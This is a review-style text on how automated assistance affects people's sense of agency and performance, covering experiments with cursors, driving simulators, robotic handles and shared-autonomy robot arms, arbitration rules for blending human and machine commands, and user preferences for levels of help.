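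*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) shows the same thing more simply in an online experiment with 180 people. Some participants pressed a key whenever they liked to produce a tone, others pressed it after the computer prompted them, and the rest only observed while the computer triggered the tone. The tone came 1.25 to 2.25 seconds later, and everyone reproduced the delay by pressing the space bar twice. On average, the reproduced delay was 29 milliseconds too short for people who chose when to press, 31 milliseconds too long for those who waited for a prompt, and 84 milliseconds too long for those who only observed. A prompt was thus enough to lengthen the perceived delay by about 60 milliseconds, even though people still produced the tone themselves. Participants had no goal to reach, so success could not make up for the lost sense of agency.

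These differences are small compared with the spread of the answers, which had a standard deviation of around 400 milliseconds. Reproducing delays online is also one of the methods that Silver and colleagues found unreliable. But the experiment helps address a doubt about the flight simulator results. Participants in the simulator were busier when they did more themselves, and busy people might judge time differently. Zanatto and colleagues varied how busy people were by having them remember either two or eight letters during each trial. Remembering eight letters made the delay seem longer in the group that waited for a prompt and made no difference in the other groups. To explain the simulator results, being busy would have to make the delay seem shorter, which it did not do in any group.

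### Taking credit for help

The clearest gain comes from the moving-dot experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which unannounced help raised participants' ratings of control when the dot responded late. The help took away much of their actual control, as the computer ignored 31.5 per cent of key presses at a lag of 100 milliseconds, 43.5 per cent at 400 and 50.4 per cent at 700. But only one of the 17 participants noticed that the dot often failed to respond while it was heading for the square.

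People probably missed it because the computer ignored a wrong turn only if the dot was already heading roughly towards the square. The experimenters had also warned participants that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control. A missing turn therefore looked like one more delay, and participants lost control without seeing much mismatch between their actions and the dot's movement.

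A statistical model that separated the direct effect of help on ratings from its indirect effect through better performance supports this reading. The direct effect was zero and the indirect effect was 0.13 in standardised units. Lag had a direct effect of −0.25 and a further −0.11 through worse performance. Wen and colleagues point out that such a model can't prove that performance caused the ratings, because they only measured both and didn't manipulate either.

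With help at a lag of 400 milliseconds, people did at least as well as they did without help at 100 milliseconds, but they still rated their control lower. If software helps the woman reach her cup sooner but makes the arm respond late, she could likewise feel less in control than she did when she steered the arm by herself.

Unlike these participants, those in a 2017 experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura were told about the help. The assistance still raised their sense of agency, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021). Knowing about help evidently doesn't stop people from crediting themselves with the improvement.

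Whether a partner is human or a computer may matter more for binding. In another experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Limerick and colleagues describe, participants and a hidden partner both pressed keys that could cause a tone. Participants showed binding when they believed the partner was human but none when they believed it was a computer, even on trials where they knew they had caused the tone themselves. However, the computer was another possible cause of the tone and did not help anyone reach a goal.

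### How much help is too much

The experiments described so far compared only a few kinds of help. Ueda and colleagues varied the amount of help more finely, in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar, which moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing width. Nobody told them that the computer was adjusting the cursor. After each trial they rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had controlled the cursor and how well they had done.

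The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. In some trials it increased the distance instead. The table lists these increases as negative help and compares each level of help with trials in which the joystick alone moved the cursor.

| Help | Rated control | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | No significant difference | Lower |
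| 33% | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues found that only at 33 per cent automation did people feel more in control than when they steered alone. From 66 to 90 per cent, they felt about as much in control as when they steered alone, but rated their performance higher. These comparisons support a more modest claim than the researchers' conclusion that the sense of agency grew with automation and began to decline above 90 per cent.

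The design makes it possible to write the two opposed effects as quantities. Let *e* be the distance from the centre at which the joystick alone would have put the cursor, and let *a* be the share of help, from 0 to 1. Then:

- the error that the participant sees = (1 − *a*) × *e*
- the distance by which the computer has shifted the cursor = *a* × *e*

More computer help always reduces the error a participant sees, but increases the mismatch between her steering and the cursor's movement. If her own steering is off by 40 pixels, 33 per cent help shifts the cursor by 13 pixels and leaves a visible error of about 27. With 95 per cent help, the computer shifts the cursor by 38 pixels and leaves an error of only 2.

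At high levels of assistance, people's own steering got worse when the screen no longer showed them their mistakes. If a participant's own error grows to 100 pixels, 95 per cent assistance reduces the visible error to 5 pixels by shifting the cursor 95 pixels from where her steering alone would have put it. The gap between her steering and the visible cursor can therefore grow steeply while her visible success hardly changes. This would explain why ratings of control held up through much of the increase in assistance and then fell. In a follow-up analysis, Ueda and colleagues found that people did feel less in control when this gap was larger.

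The trials with negative help are a good test of the success effect. When people steer equally accurately, 66 per cent help and 66 per cent hindrance shift the cursor by the same distance in opposite directions, but people rated their control significantly higher with help. Mismatch alone can't explain this, unless people notice a shift away from the target more easily than a shift towards it.

The 90 per cent figure shouldn't become a design rule. Participants never saw where their own steering would have put the cursor. The cursor also disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so they could not discover that it would have followed the bar without them. Ueda and colleagues expect the turning point to vary with the task, and suggest that it might come even later with a vehicle like a tanker, which responds so slowly that its captain cannot easily predict its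 movements. It would probably come earlier for the woman with the robot arm, because she can see the gripper drift.

### Braking for a driver and steering for one

When a driver has to slow suddenly, automatic braking should match what the driver already wants to do. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* (Wen, Yun and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator study in which 19 men drove at about 60 kilometres per hour until another car cut in 30 metres ahead and suddenly slowed. In half of the 40 trials, the driver's car began braking by itself a tenth of a second later, whereas drivers in pilot tests had taken about 0.7 seconds to reach the brake. The assistance lasted at most four seconds, and nobody told the drivers about it.

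After assisted braking, the drivers held a steadier speed and rated their own driving higher, though they did not keep a steadier distance from the car in front. Their ratings of control over the speed did not change, averaging above 5.1 out of 7 with and without assistance. Wen and colleagues conclude that assistance that matches the driver's intention can improve driving without reducing the sense of agency.

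This result supports the account less than it seems to. The drivers noticed that they were doing better and had little reason to notice any mismatch, so by that account their sense of agency should have risen. The car slowed before they had touched the brake, and this small mismatch may have cancelled the benefit. Or the study may have been too small. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference as large as the loss they had found in an earlier driving study, so they could easily have missed a slight gain or loss.

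That earlier study, by Yun and colleagues, also shows that a shared goal isn't enough to preserve the sense of agency. According to the 2019 review by Wen and colleagues, the software steered only when the car left the road, and drivers still felt less agency. No driver wants to leave the road, so the help served their goal. Steering assistance turns the car away from where the driver is steering, whereas early braking mostly does sooner what the driver was about to do anyway. Drivers may tolerate a difference in timing better than a difference in direction.

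### Help that pushes the hand

People can feel a machine pushing on their hand, so experimenters can hardly hide this kind of help. In *Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction*, Endo, Fröhner and colleagues (2020) had 22 people move a handle to one of three targets. Early in the movement, the handle briefly pushed the hand towards the correct target or a wrong one, or did not push at all. The cursor on the screen followed the hand after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated this delay. At the end of each block, they rated four statements about control, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1.

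| Push | Self-reported agency | Underestimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 56 ms |
| Towards the correct target | 0.68 | 78 ms |
| Towards a wrong target | 0.56 | 47 ms |

In a study by Endo and colleagues, people's sense of agency was highest on average when they reached without any push from the machine. The only clearly significant difference in ratings was between no push and a push in the wrong direction. Endo and colleagues write that people experienced stronger agency when the machine assisted them appropriately, but this is true only in comparison with a push in the wrong direction, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

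The ratings fit this account. Correct pushes did not make the reaches faster, and participants rarely missed a target in any condition, so the pushes added mismatch but little success. The time estimates suggest the opposite, since people underestimated the delay most after a correct push. But the type of push had no significant overall effect on those estimates. Its effect depended on the length of the delay, and the difference disappeared at 700 milliseconds.

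Physical help had a different effect in a task that was harder to do alone. In *The Role of Variability in Human–Machine Interaction Experience* (August 2026), Kille, Hagemann and colleagues had 41 people use a robot arm to move a simulated object between four points as quickly and accurately as possible. The object behaved as if it had a mass of 50 kilograms, compared with 5 kilograms for the handle in Endo and colleagues' study. Help began only once the participant pushed with a force of at least 5 newtons, so the participant always started the movement.

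The researchers compared two kinds of help. One guided the hand with constant firmness and kept it close to the same path each time. The other was gentler until the last third of the distance, where it became firmer, so people could vary their path more where precision did not matter.

| Average result | No help | Constant help | Help mainly near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to settle on the target | 2.64 s | 1.72 s | 1.61 s |
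| Error at the target | 2.35 cm | 0.69 cm | 0.60 cm |
| Sense of agency (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 5.35 | 5.46 |
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 3.69 | 4.92 | 5.80 |

Both kinds of help greatly improved performance and raised the sense of agency by more than half a point. This strongly supports the success effect, because the sense of agency rose even though people could feel the robot pushing them. The result also suggests that Endo and colleagues found no such gain because their participants had little room to improve.

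The comparison between the two kinds of help fits the account less well. People found the gentler one clearly easier to use, but their agency scores did not differ significantly. On the account, the gentler help should have given them a stronger sense of agency, because it should have caused less mismatch along the way and the results were about equally good. Kille and colleagues think that the obvious success masked the finer differences in how the movement felt.

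The questionnaire may partly explain why ratings of agency barely differed between the two kinds of help. Participants completed the Sense of Agency Scale, whose questions are not about a particular device. The scale did register the large difference between help and no help, but ratings of flow and of confidence in one's own ability showed the same pattern. Participants may have been reporting that things had gone well, whichever question they were answering.

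### When the score decides the answer

How success is measured also matters. In *Agency and Performance of Reach-to-Grasp With Modified Control of a Virtual Hand* (Nataraj, Sanford and colleagues, 2020), 16 people reached for a virtual ball and grasped it. The virtual hand could copy the real one, move more slowly or faster, tremble, or follow a mixture of the person's movement and an ideal path. In this last, automated mode, the computer's share grew steadily from nothing to everything over four seconds, but the person still had to close the fingers. A beep followed the grasp, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

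Across all the modes, people who performed better tended to show more binding, which the researchers take as evidence that agency and performance are linked. The slow hand seems to account for much of this link. It was the only mode in which binding differed significantly from the others. People overestimated the delay by 122 milliseconds with the slow hand, compared with 66 milliseconds when the virtual hand copied their own. The slow hand also had the worst performance score, which was almost inevitable because the score measured how closely the real hand followed the ideal path, and a slow virtual hand forced people to move their real hand further.

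The automated mode shows the same problem. People scored worse in it than in the mode with no modification, presumably because they steered less carefully while the computer guided the virtual hand. Yet binding was almost the same, with an average overestimate of 70 milliseconds, and people's ratings of whether the virtual hand had followed their intentions did not differ significantly between any of the modes. The experiment shows that this kind of automation can leave both measures of agency unchanged, but it provides little evidence on whether success raises agency. *Control Modification of Grasp Force Covaries Agency and Performance* (Nataraj and Sanford, 2021), a later experiment on grip force, found a similar link between binding and performance on both hard and soft surfaces, but it also compared different ways of controlling a display and does not isolate success.

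The results for the automated reach and the flight simulator also conflict. In both experiments, a computer took over what came before the final action, but this weakened binding only in the simulator. This may be because people in the reaching task still chose to go for the ball and kept moving towards it, whereas in the simulator the computer chose the heading.

### Gains in ratings without gains in binding

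The choice of measure may explain more of the disagreement than any difference between tasks. Help clearly raised the sense of agency only in people's own reports: the ratings of the moving dot, the ratings of the cursor at 33 per cent help, and the questionnaire about the robot arm. None of these experiments showed a clear increase in binding when the machine did more. The most favourable result for binding came from Kumar and Srinivasan, who found that it did not decline on successful trials.

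One explanation is that success changes the judgement of agency but not the feeling. In that case, the two effects would act on different levels of the sense of agency rather than cancel each other out, and a rating would mostly reflect the success. The other explanation is that binding is a poor measure of agency and misses a real gain. These experiments don't show which explanation is right, because the ones that found clear gains did not measure binding.

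In the experiment by Vantrepotte and colleagues, binding increased because the computer gave people more information, not because it did more of the task. They analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed a key to avoid it. On some trials the computer made the choice for them. For half of the trials it also displayed its confidence in each answer. Binding was stronger when people could see this confidence, and it varied with the computer's reliability only on those trials. Participants learned whether the answer was correct only after estimating the delay, so the outcome of that trial could not have affected their estimate. Showing people what a machine is about to do, and its confidence, may therefore protect their sense of agency in a way that success alone does not.

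## Blending human and machine commands in a robot arm

Shared autonomy lets researchers measure mismatch precisely. The software in the woman's robot arm calculates its own command many times a second and blends it with hers, so it can also calculate how much each movement differs from the one she asked for. If mismatch weakens the sense of agency, people should feel less in control as this difference grows.

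### From the joystick to the gripper

While she reaches for her cup, the software repeats five steps:

1. Read the joystick and translate the push into a velocity for the gripper, as if she were steering without help. This is the user command.
2. Infer which object she is reaching for, unless someone has already specified it.
3. Calculate a velocity that would take the gripper to that object. This is the machine command.
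4. Combine the two commands.
5. Move the arm a little way, then start again from its new position.

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) ran a loop of this kind 50 times a second.

Inferring the goal is often the hardest step. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, compare the user's path so far with the most efficient path to each object. If the user's path is fairly direct for reaching the cup but a long detour for reaching the medicine bottle, the cup is more likely to be the goal. Javdani and colleagues add that only the user's own pushes should count as evidence. Otherwise the software could guess the bottle, move the gripper towards it, and then treat that movement as evidence for its guess.

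Most systems combine the two commands with a weighted average:

output = α × machine command + (1 − α) × user command

The arbitration parameter α is the machine's share of the blended command. When α is 0, the user teleoperates the arm, and when it is 1, the machine command alone determines the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) show in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that several older kinds of assistance are special cases of this formula. For example, when a robot finishes the grasp by itself once it is close to the object, α jumps to 1 at a set distance.

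### Rules for setting α

The simplest rule keeps α fixed, say at 0.5. The alternatives let it change during the reach:

| Rule | Machine's share |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The same throughout |
| Confidence | Rises as the software becomes surer of the goal |
| Takeover | 0 while the user pushes the stick, 1 when she lets go |
| Agreement | Rises as the two commands point more nearly the same way |

For the confidence rule, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, measured confidence as max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*), where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is the distance at which confidence reaches zero. If *D* is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0.25 at 30 centimetres and 0.75 at 10. Their timid version raised α with confidence but never gave the machine full control, while their aggressive version gave it full control once confidence passed a threshold.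 Eight students tried both. On difficult reaches, the aggressive version was faster for every student when it headed for the right object. It was slower than the timid version when it headed for the wrong one.

This measure can be high simply because the gripper is passing close to an object the user doesn't want. Even when the software identifies the right object, it may be bad at picking it up. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, therefore multiply confidence in the goal by confidence in the software's own movements, which they estimate from how much its planned paths vary. When confidence in the goal is complete and the commands don't disagree, their formula gives an α of 0.95 if the planned movements look fully reliable and 0.12 if they look fully unreliable. A rule based on the goal alone gives 0.95 in both cases.

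They tested this with 12 people, who picked up and stacked small blocks. People succeeded in 83 per cent of trials without help, 10 per cent with α fixed at 0.5, 44 per cent with the goal-based rule, and 92 per cent with the combined rule. The unassisted trials always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement from 83 to 92 per cent, but it can't explain why people did so much worse with the fixed α and the goal-based rule.

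The takeover and agreement rules respond to what the user does. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared both with a fixed α of 0.5. Their agreement rule is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos φ))

where φ is the angle between the two commands. It gives 0.998 when they point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and 0.002 when they are opposite. Fourteen people used a game controller to steer a simulated arm, and 13 of them also steered a real one.

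| Success rate | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |

The software rarely succeeded alone, but it helped people who could correct it. The fixed rule brought no benefit in simulation, where one task required people to push directly against the machine command for some time. In all three versions, the arm kept moving on its own when the user let go of the stick, whereas the arm that Collier and colleagues used stopped.

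A single α can also be too crude. Bowman and Zhang (2023), in *Dimension-Specific Shared Autonomy for Handling Disagreement in Telemanipulation*, describe a standard rule that raises α as the gripper approaches the object. Under their formula, α is 0.16 at the start, 0.48 halfway and 1 on arrival. If a user is still adjusting the gripper's position near the end and plans to turn it afterwards, the software may turn it first. Bowman and Zhang instead give each direction and each rotation its own α, so the machine can help with one while leaving another to the user.

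Javdani and colleagues point out that nothing checks the combined command. No choice of α fixes this problem. If a vase stands in front of the cup, the woman may steer left around it while the software steers right. Either route would work, but averaging the two commands sends the arm into the vase.

### A worked example

Suppose the woman pushes the stick along *x*, so the user command is (1, 0), and the machine command is (0, 1), along *y*. The output is then (1 − α, α). Its angle from her command is the arctangent of α / (1 − α).

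| α | Output | Angle from the user command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0° |
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 18° |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | 72° |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 90° |

Collier and colleagues call this the disagreement angle. For commands in three dimensions they calculate it as

θ = arctan2(|output × user command|, output · user command)

The cross product measures how far the output points to the side of the user command, and the dot product measures how far the output points along that command. When α is 0.25, these are 0.25 and 0.75, which again gives an angle of 18 degrees.

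If both commands are (1, 0), the output is α × (1, 0) + (1 − α) × (1, 0) = (1, 0) for any α. The disagreement angle is therefore zero, even when the machine command alone steers the arm. On the comparator model, this help should not reduce the user's sense of agency, because she sees the movement she predicted. But when the machine command alone steers, she has no actual control over direction, and she would find this out if she changed her mind and pushed a different way.

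If the machine command is (−1, 0), directly against hers, the output is (1 − 2α, 0). When α is 0.25, the gripper moves her way at half speed. At 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.75 it moves backwards. A fixed α of 0.5 therefore works badly when a user has to push against the machine for any length of time.

### Ratings at five levels of help

In the experiment by Collier and colleagues, 24 people steered a seven-joint robot arm with a joystick. They pushed the joystick to move the gripper forwards, backwards and sideways, and twisted it to move the gripper up and down. The researchers had entered a position just in front of the object beforehand, and the machine command always pointed straight at that position. The software blended the directions of the two commands but not their speeds.

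Each person made five pairs of reaches for the small can, without knowing the settings. In the second reach of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with each value used once. In the first reach, α differed from that value by 0 to 0.4. Participants said which reach involved more help, or whether the two were equal. Most could tell when the settings differed by 0.2 or more, but when they differed by 0.1, most called them equal.

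Participants also rated four statements about the second reach on a five-point scale: that the arm had obeyed their will, that they had controlled its movement, that it had *not* moved as intended, and that they had caused the movement. The researchers had adapted these statements from *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2019), a study in which two people shared one virtual body. With the negative statement reverse-scored, ratings on all four fell as α rose.

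Ratings fell unevenly. They did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25, or between 0.75 and 1, on any of the four statements, while every other pair of settings differed on all four. People may have noticed the larger changes in the middle of the range. In the worked example, where the commands are at right angles, the disagreement angle grows by 18 degrees in the first and last quarters of the range of settings and by 27 degrees in each of the middle two. But these steps are nearly equal when the commands differ only slightly, and the pattern could also arise because ratings near either end of a five-point scale have little room to move.

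People also feel less agency when they share control with another person, so the loss that Collier and colleagues found is not specific to robots. *ShareYourReality* (2024) describes three earlier experiments in which a weighted average of two people's movements moved a shared avatar. This is the same formula, with a second person in place of the machine. In all three experiments, people felt more agency when their own weight was larger.

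### Estimating agency while the arm moves

Collier and colleagues propose using the disagreement angle as a real-time proxy for one part of the sense of agency. The software could lower α whenever the angle grew too large. For example, to keep the angle below 20 degrees, α would have to be below about 0.27 when the commands are at right angles, but could rise to 1 when they point in the same direction.

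The evidence for the proxy is a plot of each reach's average angle against its average rating. Reaches with large angles mostly had ratings below the neutral point. The researchers give no correlation for this plot, and α alone could produce the pattern, since raising it increases the angle and might lower the ratings for reasons other than the angle. A better test would hold α constant and vary how far the machine command departs from the user's.

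Collier and colleagues justify the angle with the comparator model and say that it may capture only the immediate feeling of agency. But they compared it with judgements of agency that people gave after the reach. Those judgements may partly restate how much help people thought they had received, since the same participants also had to estimate that.

Other results suggest that the sense of agency depends on more than direction. Lag lowered ratings of control in the moving-dot experiment, yet an arm that follows the stick perfectly but half a second late has a disagreement angle of zero. Fribourg and colleagues found that people judged their real share of control over the virtual body well, but overestimated their agency when they could anticipate its movement. A drift that the woman expects may therefore bother her less than a surprising one of the same size. Sound can also change how a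 movement feels without changing α. In *Auditory Feedback for Enhanced Sense of Agency in Shared Control*, Morita, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that adding sounds while people steered a virtual gripper reduced the loss of agency at a medium level of automation.

The angle is still a useful measure of the help itself. Du and colleagues calculate its cosine and call the average "control friendliness". It was 0.09 with the fixed rule, 0.46 with the goal-based rule and 0.71 with the combined rule, equivalent to steady angles of about 85, 62 and 44 degrees. A questionnaire after the session would not have shown how often, or by how much, the arm deviated from the user's commands.

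### Does better performance cost agency?

Collier and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency and performance may trade off against each other. Their main evidence is that longer paths correlated with higher ratings of agency, but this correlation could arise simply because α affects both.

The relationship could even be reversed at each value of α, where the people with the shortest paths might have felt most in control, as the experiments on success would suggest. The combined data could still show longer paths going with higher ratings, because reaches with little help would have both. Separate correlations for each value of α would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report them.

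The correlation also treats 120 reaches, five from each of 24 people, as if they came from 120 different people. Someone who tends to steer in wide curves and give high ratings contributes that pattern five times, so the true uncertainty is larger than the tiny p-value suggests. This problem matters less for the drop in ratings between low and high settings, which was large on all four statements.

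Path length is an awkward measure of performance here because the machine command points straight at the goal. At α = 1, the gripper takes the shortest path almost regardless of what the user does, so treating that path as optimal guarantees that more help will look better. A user might have good reasons to take a longer path, such as keeping the gripper away from a full glass. Measuring time, collisions or failed grasps would have been fairer.

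The software also had the right goal from the start. A system in someone's kitchen has to infer the goal, and a wrong inference lowers performance along with agency, so more help then has no benefit. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, people did far worse with two of the three kinds of help than with none. Of the three, the one that stayed closest to the user's direction succeeded most often. The researchers didn't ask specifically about the sense of agency, but if the disagreement angle tracks it at all, better help could improve agency and performance together.

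Javdani and colleagues provide a stronger test of the trade-off, because their software had to infer the goal and they measured success and time. They analysed data from 22 people who used a joystick to line up a robot's fork with one of three bites of food. They compared four conditions: steering alone, blending with a confidence rule, a method that starts to help before the goal is clear by moving towards all three bites at once, and full autonomy, in which the robot did everything. Ratings of "I felt in control" fell significantly at each step in that order.

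Blending was not statistically significantly faster or more successful than steering alone, so people gave up some felt control for little benefit. For 69 per cent of the time, the software couldn't identify the goal confidently enough to help, including the awkward early part when people had to turn the fork downwards. The method that helped from the beginning was faster and more successful than steering alone, but people felt less in control of it. Full autonomy was faster still, but the robot also chose which bite to pick up, so the low ratings there reflect losing that choice as well as losing the steering.

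A loss of agency is harder to detect when the user's own commands are unreliable. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy people controlled simulated kitchen robots with eye movements and brain signals, which the software often misread. At the lowest of three levels of automation, people steered the robot and chose each action. At the middle level they picked a destination and the robot drove there, and at the highest they only picked a meal and a drink. Positive feelings of agency differed across the three levels overall (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly from each other. The comparison closest to significance showed a higher score at the middle level than at the highest. The study didn't blend human and machine commands, so it doesn't directly contradict Collier and colleagues. But it suggests that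 people may have little sense of agency to lose when the software often misreads their commands.

On this evidence, people usually feel less in control of a robot arm when the software does more of the steering. Whether they perform better depends on how well the software infers their goal and carries out the movement.

### Letting people set α

If people dislike losing control, we would expect them to turn the help down when they can. In 2016 Jain and Argall, in *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy*, proposed letting users of assistive devices adjust the help with a knob, a slider or large buttons. After consulting an occupational therapist and a user with quadriplegia, they designed the buttons for people who can't use their fingers. The control could set either α itself or the most help the software may give once it is confident of the goal. They argued that a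 rule fixed in advance can't suit everyone, because people differ in their abilities and in how much help they want.

Collier and colleagues built an arm with such a dial, and the same 24 people used it in the second part of the study. They grasped a thin water bottle, which was easy, and a golf ball on a tee, which needed more precise alignment. Each person reached for each object twice in each of two places, for a total of 192 trials across all participants. The dial started at 0.5 every time. A screen showed the current setting, and participants could change it before or during the reach. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter.

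| Average α during the trial | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| At or near 0.5 | 53.6% |
| Near 1 (full autonomy) | 20.3% |
| 0 (teleoperation) | 4.7% |
| Elsewhere | 21.4% |

Feeling less agency with more help did not lead people to choose little help. They had reported the most agency with little or no help, but they turned the help off completely in only about nine trials and chose nearly full autonomy in about 39. Those who stayed at 0.5 also accepted a setting where ratings of agency had been significantly lower than at 0 or 0.25.

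The percentages are weaker evidence of what people wanted than they appear. Participants kept the dial near the default in more than half of the trials, and in two-thirds they didn't touch it after the trial began. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, and they suspect that using the dial while steering took too much attention. Only 15.6 per cent of trials included a change large enough for participants to notice, by the standard of the earlier test. Starting the dial at 0 for some people and at 1 for others would have shown how strongly the default influenced their choices.

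People also had little reason to refuse help in this task. The machine always headed for the right object, a failed grasp had no consequences for them, and the arm still stopped when they released the stick. The water bottle and the golf ball didn't matter to them outside the experiment. The researchers didn't ask about agency during these trials, so we don't know whether the people who turned the help up still felt in control, or felt less in control and didn't mind.

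## Which level of assistance robot users prefer

The settings people chose on the dial are weak evidence of what someone would want from a robot arm she depends on every day. Other researchers have asked people to rank or rate different amounts of help, or to adjust the help until they were satisfied. These methods show what someone prefers only if she has tried the alternatives. Someone who has only steered an arm by hand can report that she likes it, but not whether she would prefer having help.

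### Do people turn down help that works?

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to pick up and place objects with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. They practised for one or two hours a week over three weeks. Some controlled the arm manually, and the others supervised it while it worked autonomously. By the end, both groups took about as long to finish a task. The autonomous group put in significantly less effort, but their satisfaction was not correspondingly higher.

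Other researchers have read this as a preference for manual control. Collier and colleagues cite a higher mean satisfaction score for manual control. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022), which appears to discuss the same study, says the patients wanted to control the robot manually even though it took more effort. But each participant used only one mode, so none of them could choose between the two. With ten people split between two modes, one or two easily pleased participants could also have raised a group's average.

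*Cyber Human Interaction* reports that people who steered manually were about equally satisfied however well they did, while satisfaction with the autonomous robot depended heavily on how many mistakes it made. Perhaps people forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. The manual group also became faster and needed fewer commands over the three weeks, and they may have enjoyed improving.

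In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let each participant compare levels of help. Four of the 17 had spinal cord injuries. Everyone used a joystick to steer a robot arm in two tasks: reaching for a mug or a box, and reaching into one of two bowls with a spoon. The software blended its commands with theirs using a confidence rule.

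Before each task, participants tried teleoperation and three preset levels of help. They then asked an operator for changes until they were satisfied, which took ten minutes on average. If someone asked for "more", the operator raised the maximum share of control the software could take and let it start helping at lower confidence. If someone asked for more help and then immediately for less, the next adjustment was half as large.

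The researchers compared each person's own setting with the highest preset. In 7 of the 34 rounds of tuning, people took at least one standard error longer with their own setting. In 14 rounds, they switched the joystick from one set of movements to another more often, which is a sign of extra effort. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some people preferred to keep more control, and that saving time or effort was not people's only aim.

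The result for time is weaker than it looks because people made only three reaches at each setting. Even if their own setting and the highest preset were equally fast, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 7 out of 34 rounds. The result for switching is harder to explain by chance, provided the researchers applied the same margin to it.

The two groups differed more clearly in the second task. Participants began it with the setting they had chosen for the first task and could change it again. The 13 uninjured participants reduced the help and performed worse, whereas the four with spinal cord injuries increased it and became faster. Without help, those four had been much slower than the others, so they had more to gain from it. Everyone ended up with at least the lowest preset level of help, and participants rated its usefulness at 5.9 out of 7 on average.

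Many people with severe mobility impairments rely on someone else to eat several times a day. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm feed pieces of fruit to ten people with mobility impairments in a laboratory. In the version with the least autonomy, the user picked a piece of fruit and then made three more decisions: whether the fork should go in vertically or at an angle, when it should approach the mouth, and whether it should arrive level or tilted. In the versions with partial autonomy, the robot made one of these three decisions.

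The participants showed no clear preference for partial autonomy. The robot made every movement even in the least autonomous version, so they were comparing giving more instructions with giving fewer. The result therefore doesn't show that they would rather have steered the arm themselves. Leaving one decision to the robot saved little effort, and some users may have thought the saving wasn't worth the risk of the robot guessing wrong.

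Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the different versions. They seemed to favour the least autonomous version, especially when they expected certain errors to happen often, but the differences were not statistically significant. The viewers also didn't have to give the instructions themselves, so this version may have looked less tiring than it would be to use at every meal.

### When the help makes a large difference

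People seem to give up control more readily when they get enough in return. Two papers cite an experiment by You and Hauser, in which people controlled a robot arm with a two-dimensional input. Javdani and colleagues cite it as evidence that people prefer more help on difficult tasks, even when it leaves them with less control. Gopinath and colleagues cite it as evidence that people accept a loss of control only if their performance improves significantly.

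A moderate gain in performance may not be enough to make users prefer more assistance. In a grasping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, ten people used both ordinary blending and the method that starts to help before the user's goal is clear. They finished faster and steered less with the second method, but their opinions of the two were mixed, and they described a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly.

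The value of help also depends on whether the software has guessed the user's goal correctly. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa examined how the type of help, the correctness of the guess and the difficulty of the task affected performance and preferences. In their longer 2013 paper, they conclude that the machine's share of control should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is. On that view, it makes little sense to look for one level of help that people prefer. A user who wants her cup might welcome an arm that takes over to reach for it, but resent the same arm if it takes over and heads for the medicine bottle instead.

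Shared autonomy made an unusually large difference on the real robot arm in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, raising the success rate from 34.5 per cent to as much as 77.4 per cent. The 13 participants, who had no disabilities, used the arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. Each tried teleoperation and all three kinds of shared autonomy without knowing which was active, and none ranked teleoperation first.

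However, these 13 people did not necessarily want less control. Six of them ranked the takeover rule first, more than chose any other option, and it was the only rule ranked significantly above teleoperation. It gives users full control whenever they push the stick, and on average they steered 44 per cent of the time. But it also had the highest success rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people preferred it for the control or for the success rate.

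Fourteen people, including these 13, also ranked the four modes in simulation. Seven ranked the agreement rule first and six ranked takeover first, so at most one chose a fixed α of 0.5. The fixed rule brought no benefit in simulation, and people found it slightly more tiring than teleoperation. Four people ranked it first on the real arm, where it nearly doubled the success rate. This suggests that people judged the help largely by its results.

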